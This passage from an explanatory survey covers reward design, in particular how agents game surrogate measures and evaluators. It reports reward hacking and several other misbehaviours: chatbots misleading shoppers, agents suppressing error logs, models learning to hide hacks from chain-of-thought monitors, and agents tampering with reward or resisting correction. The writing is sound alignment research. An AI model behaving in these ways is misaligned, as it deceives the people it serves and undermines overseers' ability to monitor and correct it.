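A treatment can even improve a surrogate that predicts good outcomes but make the outcome worse, which is called the *surrogate paradox*. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose results Echt and colleagues published in 1991. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress them. The trial compared the drugs with placebo only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). An agent rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have prescribed the drugs.

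In CAST, the drugs harmed patients by a route that the count of extra beats did not capture. But the paradox can occur even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. Suppose half of a video service's users are fans, who watch a lot, and 90% of them renew their subscriptions. The other half watch little, and 50% of them renew. In the company's records, the renewal rate is 40 points higher for heavy viewers than for light viewers. Now the company introduces autoplay, which makes everyone watch a lot. 90% of the fans still renew, but the others tire of the service and only 40% of them renew. Based on its records, the company would expect renewals to rise from 70% to 90%, but they fall to 65%.

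Autoplay affected renewals only by increasing viewing. The prediction failed because being a fan raises both viewing and renewals, and the records don't show who is a fan. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of this hidden confounding, which can make short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls. Measuring more of the ways a treatment affects the outcome doesn't remove the confounding.

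### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues turn Prentice's idea into a method for estimating long-term effects from two sets of data. One is an experiment that records each person's treatment and early results but has not run long enough to record the late outcome $Y$. The other consists of past records with early results and late outcomes, but no information about treatment. From the past records, they estimate the *surrogate index*

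$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x],$$

where $S$ may contain many early measurements and $X$ describes the person before treatment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 1 percentage point higher, and each extra point in reading with one 2 percentage points higher. The predicted effect on graduation is then 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 percentage points.

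The method needs three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, who gets the treatment is as good as random, given $X$.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's criterion holds, given $S$ and $X$.
- *Comparability*: people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment as in the past records, which must also cover every combination of $S$ and $X$ that occurs in the experiment.

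Combining several measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. If schooling affects wages through maths, language and social skills, a maths test alone misses the effects through language and social skills. Athey and colleagues also give an example from advertising, where clicks correlate with purchases in records of informative ads, but a clickbait ad gets clicks from people who don't want the product. Adding time spent on the website reduces the error, because visitors who came for the clickbait soon leave.

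Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, a lottery assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues then hid most of the Riverside data and tried to recover this figure from the first few quarters there and the records of 13,725 people in three other places:

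| Quarters of data from Riverside | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The effect on early employment was a poor predictor of the long-run effect because the programme helped people most in the first years. After six quarters, the index was close to the actual long-run effect, which could not be measured for another seven and a half years.

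Since Athey and colleagues had the late outcomes, they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy held fairly well. After accounting for six quarters of early results, being in the programme predicted a further change of only 0.4 percentage points in long-run employment, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with the same early results. The error was small enough here that the index was still nearly right.

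A designer who doesn't yet have the late outcomes cannot run these tests, and Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone cannot show whether the assumptions hold. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, so they don't show whether the programme helps. To make the assumptions more credible, Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments.

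There is some evidence that the index also leads to good decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing which customers a company should target. Optimising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company already did, but from the second month on, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studies experiments at Netflix and concludes that short tests with an index are probably worth their lower reliability, because the company can run more of them.

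Practitioners often use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric as the short-run effect on that same metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, multiplying the effect after six quarters by 0.55 would have given the correct long-run effect, but a programme whose benefits grew over time would need a different factor.

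In all these cases, people chose treatments that resembled what had been tried before. An agent that maximises the index searches for whatever raises it most, which may be something absent from the past records, such as drilling or clickbait. According to the error formulas that Athey and colleagues derive, a failure of comparability does little harm if the treatment barely changes the surrogates. But a reward based on the index gives the agent a reason to change them as much as it can.

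### Paying for means as if they were ends

A surrogate index predicts a later outcome, so its effect as a reward depends on how often the designer gives it. Rewarding a tutor once for a pupil's predicted chance of graduating is harmless if the prediction is right. If the designer gives that reward every week, the tutor gets the most reward by bringing a pupil to a promising stage and keeping the pupil there.

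Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this mistake. They assume that the designer cares about the average utility per step and that each state has its own utility $u(s)$. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state measures how promising it is. It is the expected total of future utility, minus the best possible average at each step, if the agent starts in $s$ and acts optimally. A reward $r$ *conflates* utility and value if there are constants $c>0$, $k$ and $0<\beta\le1$ such that

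$$c\,r(s)+k=(1-\beta)\,u(s)+\beta\,V(s).$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta=1$, the agent is rewarded for value alone. The constants are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policies are best.

Their example is the source of Van Roy's three states from earlier, where the agent reaches the goal only through the intermediate state and $\varepsilon$ is its chance of leaving the common state at each attempt. Let the goal be worth 100 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, and suppose that the designer wrongly pays 5 for the intermediate state:

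| State | Utility | Value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.06 | 5 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 100 |

Only differences in value matter, so the table sets the value of the common state to 0. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state for each step in the intermediate state and each step at the goal. Its average utility is (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97, and its average reward is 105/102, or about 1.03. Staying in the intermediate state gives an average reward of 5, so the agent stays there, even though its average utility is then −1, the worst possible.

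The designer's mistaken reward of 5 for the intermediate state is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, and any reward above 0.99 would have had the same effect. The reward in the table has a degree of conflation of about 0.06, but a degree just above 0.02 would be enough to cause it.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this sensitivity occurs in the example for any fixed degree of conflation, however small. If the goal is worth enough and the chance of leaving the common state is low enough, every policy that is optimal for the reward has an average utility of −1. For a degree of 0.1, their proof shows that this happens whenever the goal is worth more than 900 and the chance is below about 0.033.

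The designer could have used the same values safely as a potential. The penalty of 99.03 for returning to the common state would then cancel the bonuses of 97.06 for reaching the intermediate state and 1.97 for reaching the goal, and staying in the intermediate state would earn no bonus. If the designer instead gives the value itself as a bonus, the agent receives 97.06 again at every step it stays in the intermediate state.

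Another safe way to use value is to reward each action with its *advantage*, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best actions then earn 0 and all others earn less. In the example, staying in the intermediate state earns −1.97, because the agent loses 1 and forgoes the best average of 0.97. This reward has the right optimum, but errors in estimating the advantage can change it. If the designer overestimates the advantage of staying by 2, staying earns 0.03 per step and becomes the best policy. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when a learned reward only approximated the advantage.

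An environment is prone to this failure if the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely but can stay indefinitely in states that lead to them. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. If short periods of resistance earn reward and a cured patient stops coming, the program earns the most reward by asking for one-minute exercises forever. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to shut down but gets reward for each step towards shutting down may keep taking such steps and never finish.

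The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards. But trained agents have failed in much the same way. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people's judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Finishing the level would have ended both the game and the reward.

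### How value gets into a learned reward

Nobody told the Atari agent that the top of the ladder was a goal in itself. The idea can come from the way systems learn rewards. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, called *partial trajectories*, and picks the better one. The learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one assumes that they compare the *partial return*, which is the total utility within each clip:

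$$\Pr(h\text{ over }h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T'-1}u(s'_t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the totals are equal, the person picks each clip with probability 0.5. If $h$'s total is higher by 1, the person picks $h$ with probability 0.73.

People also think about what happens after the clip ends. In an example of Van Roy's, a robot has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid, and only the treasure has utility. One clip shows the robot moving towards the treasure and another shows it moving away, but the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either. Both clips have a partial return of zero, so the model predicts that people will pick each equally often. Most people would pick the clip where the robot gets closer. To fit their choices, the learner has to treat the squares near the treasure as valuable in themselves.

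Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model in which people compare the *bootstrapped return* instead, which adds the value of the clip's last state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u(s_t)+V(s_T).$$

Suppose that people choose in this way but the learner assumes they compare partial returns. In the three-state example, one clip shows the agent failing to leave the common state, and another shows it reaching the intermediate state. People almost always pick the second clip because its last state has a value 97 higher. The learner attributes the whole difference to the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, then with enough data the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent then gets stuck whenever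 the goal is worth more than about 1.01. The goal is only worth pursuing if it is worth more than 1, so the agent gets stuck in nearly every case that matters. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of utility and value, which can be just as bad.

A learner can estimate $u$ and $V$ separately if it assumes that people choose by the bootstrapped return. Suppose two clips both end at the goal. In the first, the agent spends one step in the common state and one in the intermediate state, and in the second it spends both steps in the intermediate state. Because the clips end in the same state, the value of that state cancels, whatever the person believes about the future. The person picks the first clip with probability 0.73, so the learner can infer that a step in the intermediate state is worse by 1 than a step in the common state. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can infer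 people's goals from such choices even if their beliefs about the future are wrong, provided that people choose according to the model. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a learner can separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example a small error is enough to make the learned reward's optimal policy perform poorly under the true reward.

### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask people for their judgement after the outcome, when they no longer have to forecast it. This matters most if the agent can influence the forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Each simulated shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. The utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the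 lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons between conversations, with a larger model playing the shopper. In one version, the shopper judged each conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, called *hindsight* feedback, a model first simulated the outcome, and the shopper judged the conversation after learning whether the product met the requirement. On a scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 but a utility of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Chatbots trained on immediate feedback had learned to mislead shoppers, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

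Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after they learned whether their purchase was suitable:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

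The first row shows why the immediate rating is a bad surrogate. Customers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, but one chatbot resulted in a loss and the other in a gain.

Simulating the outcome also avoids the wait for a real one. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulator's predictions. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, utility was still 0.12. But the chatbot is still trained to maximise a simulated outcome, so if the simulator consistently overrates a product, training rewards the chatbot for recommending it. In the shopping task, the outcome follows almost directly from a list of product features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes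 with many stages.

The evaluator also has to see far enough ahead. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the outcome and utility per step lies between 0 and 1, Liang and colleagues show that the comparison between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. The error can still be as large as 36 after 100 steps, but it is below 0.005 after 1,000. Without discounting, the formula puts no limit on the error. An evaluator who sees only a factory's first nine years may prefer a policy that bankrupts it in the tenth.

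## Rewards from an evaluator who knows less than the agent

When no instrument measures the outcome, a designer can ask someone to judge what the agent did and use the judgement as the reward. Paul Christiano calls this *direct supervision*. The evaluator reads a transcript of an episode, thinks about it for as long as necessary using any available tools, and scores it from 0 to 1. Christiano assumes that the evaluator is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions, and asks how to set up the evaluation so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

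An evaluator who is smarter than the agent can still reward the wrong work, because the agent knows how it made the work and the evaluator may not. Suppose someone asks the agent for an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent has to look at only one picture, but the evaluator may have to compare the result with every picture in existence to find out that it is a copy. A smarter evaluator is better at comparing two pictures, but still doesn't know which picture the agent copied. Say that the agent's own work would score 0.6, while a copy scores 0.9 if it passes as original and 0 if the evaluator finds the source. Copying then has the higher average score if the evaluator finds the source less than a third of the time. An evaluator who can check 10,000 pictures out of a million finds it 1% of the time, so copying scores 0.89 on average.

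Christiano concludes that the evaluator has to be better *informed* than the agent about what is good. The reason is a standard fact about conditional expectations. Let $I_A$ be everything the agent knows when it acts, including how it chose its action, and let $I_E$ be everything the evaluator knows when giving the score $\mathbb{E}[u\mid I_E]$. If the two start from the same prior beliefs and $I_E$ includes all of $I_A$, then

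$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid I_E]\,\big|\,I_A\big]=\mathbb{E}[u\mid I_A].$$

If the evaluator knows everything the agent knows, the agent's best forecast of its score is also its best forecast of the utility, so the same action maximises both. If the agent knows something the evaluator doesn't, the two forecasts can differ. The agent nearly always knows more than the evaluator about its own action, because it did the computation that led to it.

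Christiano also considers two approaches in which the evaluator demonstrates the task. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns to produce transcripts that look like the evaluator's. One way to train it is to reward it when a second network can't tell its transcripts from the evaluator's, but a copied picture is as hard for that network to detect as for a person. Imitation also works badly when the agent is less able than the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stands 99 times out of 100. A clumsier agent should stack slowly, but it never sees anyone do that. It may instead stack quickly and fail every time, since this resembles the 1% of demonstrations in which the tower fell.

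In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent is rewarded according to a function inferred from the evaluator's behaviour. If that function grades transcripts, it has the same trouble with copied pictures as any other evaluator. Christiano therefore thought direct supervision was more promising, unless someone found a better way to represent what the evaluator wants.

### Guessing what the agent did

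An evaluator who doesn't see what the agent did has to make an assumption about it. Let $q(\pi')$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to the agent's having used policy $\pi'$. After seeing the record $o$, the evaluator's estimate of the utility is

$$m(o)=\frac{\sum_{\pi'}q(\pi')\,P_{\pi'}(o)\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid o,\pi']}{\sum_{\pi'}q(\pi')\,P_{\pi'}(o)}.$$

Take the grain store again, where the owner sees only a photo of the surface. Suppose that sound grain always looks good, so that a bad photo earns 0. If the owner assumes that the robot dried the grain, a good photo means sound grain with probability 0.9/0.93, or about 0.97. Here is what each policy earns on average under three assumptions:

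| What the owner assumes | Reward for a good photo | Drying | Covering | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot dried the grain | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| The robot covered the surface | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| All three policies are equally likely | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Covering earns the most in every row. (The second row also assumes a reward of 0 for a bad photo, which the owner expects never to see.) No other belief about the robot would make drying strictly best, because the estimate would still be a reward based on the photo, and drying fails the mixture test.

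In the second row, the owner correctly believes that the robot covers the grain, and the score of 0.20 is right for what the robot does. The robot still has no reason to change, because drying would score only 0.19. An evaluator can score an agent's actual behaviour accurately and still give it the wrong incentives, because incentives also depend on the scores the agent would get for behaving differently.

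The estimate gives every policy its true expected utility if the evaluator always knows which policy the agent used, or if Prentice's criterion for surrogates holds, so that a given record implies the same expected utility under every policy. Hindsight feedback would also work if the owner ever learned what happened to the grain.

### Human feedback from partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for rewards learned from people's choices between clips, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. In the paper's model, the agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only observations and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator chooses as in the earlier model, except that they compare the returns they expect given their beliefs. Standard RLHF treats these choices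 as if the evaluator had seen the full state. With enough data and deterministic observations, it trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried. To put numbers on this, suppose that installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure with an error message −2, a hidden failure −3, and not trying 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent:

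| Policy | True value | Apparent value if $p=0.3$ | Apparent value if $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

Hiding errors looks best whenever $p$ is below two thirds. Unlike the owner of the grain store, this evaluator can fix the problem by being suspicious enough.

But an evaluator's suspicion can also make the outcome worse. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose success is worth 4 with a silent log and 3 with a long one, and no attempt is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, a silent success looks worth only 2, so the agent turns on detailed logging. Lang and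 colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They call the first of these failures *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and prove that there are no others. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return of policy $\pi$, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. The apparent value is then

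$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J_u(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose RLHF produces a suboptimal policy that looks best to the evaluator, while a truly optimal policy looks worse. The suboptimal policy has higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lower $J_u$ than the optimal one, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be higher. The evaluator therefore overestimates it more (deceptive inflation), underestimates it less (overjustification), or both. Deception, as defined here, doesn't require intent, only that a policy scores well by increasing the evaluator's errors.

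One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the model when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF found the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method found the right one in three, though the theory suggests that one of these was luck. The corrected method can still fail because some differences in utility never affect the evaluator's choices. In the first example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks that 10% of successes come from agents that suppress errors, then valuing every success at 4 leads to the same choices as valuing a success at 3 without suppression and 13 with it, because 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4. With the second pair of values, suppressing errors is the best policy.

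Lang and colleagues prove that, without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. But someone still has to find out what the evaluator believes, and people don't have beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment.

### Explanations from the agent

A more direct remedy is to give the evaluator the missing information. If the agent looked at a painting while drawing, the evaluator can find out which one. If it memorised the painting during training, there may be no record of which one it copied. Christiano suggests training the agent to produce explanations that help the evaluator, for example by pointing out similarities between its picture and pictures it has seen. But a useful explanation may lower the agent's score. In the earlier example, an agent that admits to copying gets 0 instead of 0.89, so it also needs an incentive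 to explain.

Many language models already write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o could detect when o3-mini, a stronger model, was cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. This was far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone, which supports Christiano's view that information matters more than ability. When the researchers made the monitor's judgement part of the reward, the agents improved at first, but with more training they learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

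Google reported a measured case of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The figures here come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

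If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the others fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence about the increase in hacking. The run was small and was not part of training any production model, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to other training runs.

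The penalty failed as a reward for the same reason the photo did. The model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Dragan and Popa use the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still read the reasoning and investigate what it reveals, as long as they don't use the findings to penalise the words in training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

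### Asking the agent what it believes

An owner who could trust the robot's answers could just ask it whether the grain was sound. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem informally in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines it mathematically and proves two results about feedback.

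The formal model is a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. A variable is *latent* if the developers don't observe it directly, and the reward cannot depend directly on latent variables. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model and observations. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report may give an honest answer that isn't truthful. The two properties coincide if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the right answer, so developers might hope to get honest agents by rewarding correct answers.

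The reward depends on what the evaluator thinks is correct, even when the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it always gives the answer the evaluator believes. They say the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal in all training situations is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

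Suppose the robot has covered the grain, and its reward is 1 if its answer to "is the grain sound?" matches the owner's verdict. The robot gives the grain only a 0.2 chance of being sound, so the honest answer is no. But the owner sees a good photo, assumes the robot dried the grain, and concludes that it is sound, so "yes" always earns 1 and the honest answer earns 0. Random mistakes do less harm. If the owner inspected the grain but recorded the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the honest answer would earn 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on average, and "yes" would earn 0.26.

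In this case the reward itself has the wrong optimum, so the alignment condition already fails in training. The other theorem covers feedback that is perfect in training. Suppose the owner opens every bin during the training period and never makes a mistake. "Answer correctly" and "answer what the owner will conclude" then always earn the same reward. The next winter, the owner has only the photo, and the two rules give different answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes anywhere outside training, and training does not favor any one of the agents that are equally capable in training, then training may produce the evaluation simulator. Mikulik's agent similarly learned to go to red things because every door in training was red.

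Despite the paper's title, the theorem shows only that training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest agent. It doesn't show that training can't produce one, or how likely a dishonest agent is. Most of the result comes from the premise of indifference, which means that the algorithm might output either agent as far as the developers know. Real training methods are probably not indifferent, since they tend to find some solutions more easily than others. An evaluation simulator could be harder to learn because it has to model the evaluator as well as the world. But an honest agent has to translate what it knows into terms that people use, which could be even harder. Friedl and colleagues leave out the translation problem by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables.

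Researchers should be able to study the premise experimentally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If researchers could measure honesty as a trait, they could use such a framework to check whether a particular training method makes it more common.

Incentive schemes from economics don't get around the theorems. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object, whereas Friedl and colleagues want a system that answers people's questions honestly even when no reward depends on the answer.

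### Debate

A second agent can supply information that the first has reason to leave out. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two agents argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, with a reward only for the winner. Suppose one agent presents a copied picture as original. The other can show the judge the picture it was copied from, so the judge has to compare only two pictures instead of looking through a million. The paper describes the gain in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who hears from one agent can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two agents that play optimally, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class.

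In the grain store, suppose the robot has covered one bin out of a hundred and the owner has time to dig into only one. A random choice would find the fresh layer 1% of the time, but an opponent who knows what the robot did can name the right bin. If the owner can't dig at all, debate doesn't help much. One agent claims that the robot dried the grain, the other claims that the robot covered it, and both claims fit the photo. Debate reduces how much evidence the evaluator has to check, but the evaluator still needs access to some evidence that distinguishes the answers. The opponent must also know where to find that evidence, and the agents must not gain from cooperating against the evaluator.

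### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem about perfect feedback covers training strategies based only on behaviour. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator may behave identically in training, but they compute their answers differently, and a developer who could see that difference could prefer one to the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, to provide feedback.

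Suppose half the agents produced by a training method are honest, and a test of their internal activity classifies 90% of each group correctly. An agent that passes the test is honest with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. But if developers use the test as a reward, training also favours dishonest agents whose internal activity passes it. The test might then no longer be 90% accurate, much as the share of silent hacks changed in Google's run. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training, though repeatedly discarding agents that fail them still selects for agents that pass.

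Even a test kept out of training has to identify what the agent believes. Friedl and colleagues note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs. Lang and colleagues add that a person who queries a model's beliefs has to translate them from the model's concepts into human ones. Any utility defined on an agent's own model faces the same obstacle.

### Interfering with the reward process

Besides exploiting what the evaluator doesn't know, an agent may be able to change the process that produces its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from finding a behaviour that a badly designed reward overrates. *Reward tampering* means that the agent inappropriately influences the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information that the agent receives about the world. In one hypothetical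 example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward. Another example is partly real. Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has an incentive to tamper. Causing an event is an *instrumental goal* for an agent if the agent can cause it and the event increases the reward the agent receives. In a causal influence diagram, this is possible only if the event lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. A designer can therefore rule out an incentive by removing every such path. A path can exist without an incentive, because the influence along it may be zero.

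One way to remove the incentive is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the agent gets 1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. Pushing only the diamond into the area earns 1. If the agent could change the function to give 1 for rocks too, it could push everything in and receive 4. But that plan is worth 1 − 3 = −2 under the current function, so an agent that judges plans by the current function won't change it.

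Judging plans by the current reward function creates another problem if the designer got that function wrong. A correction may look as bad as sabotage under the current function, so the agent may have a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates as tampering too. This approach also doesn't protect the function's inputs, so if the function depends on a photo, the agent may still interfere with the camera.

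Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with how its reward is provided. They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it on as the agent's reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that the reward depends on the number displayed and the hypothesis that it depends on what the camera sees. The agent can easily test which is right by putting a different number in front of the camera. If the second hypothesis is right, it can then secure the maximum reward by keeping control of the camera, including against people who would stop it. The argument relies on stated assumptions, including that the agent plans well under uncertainty, loses little by testing, and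 has some way to intervene. Designers can try to make each assumption false, for example by giving the agent few ways to affect the world or by making it pursue only near-term reward.

### Approving steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", takes the last of these routes. An evaluator judges how promising each step looks for the long run. Training adjusts the step using only that judgement and any immediate reward, so later outcomes have no effect on it.

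Suppose on Monday the robot can either service the dryer or turn the camera towards a clean corner of the store, and its reward depends on a photo taken on Friday. Servicing the dryer leads to a good photo with probability 0.93, and turning the camera guarantees one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's action with Friday's reward, so it favours turning the camera. With MONA, the only reward for Monday's action is the owner's approval, perhaps 0.8 for servicing the dryer and 0.1 for turning the camera, so the robot services the dryer even if nobody anticipated how it could exploit the camera on Friday.

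Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in several settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this. But MONA prevents only plans that need more than one step to earn reward. If the robot can cover the grain and get its reward in one step, MONA doesn't remove the incentive to do so, and the owner needs a record of what the robot did.

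Approval satisfies the alignment condition if the step that the evaluator approves of most is always part of a policy that is best for $u$. An approval reward is partly deontological, since the evaluator judges actions by how they look in advance, and so the agent's foresight is limited to the evaluator's. If an agent found an unfamiliar way to cure cancer, its early steps would get no credit during training for the eventual cure. They would be rewarded only if the evaluator recognised them as promising before anyone knew that they worked.

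## Rewards that measure only part of what matters

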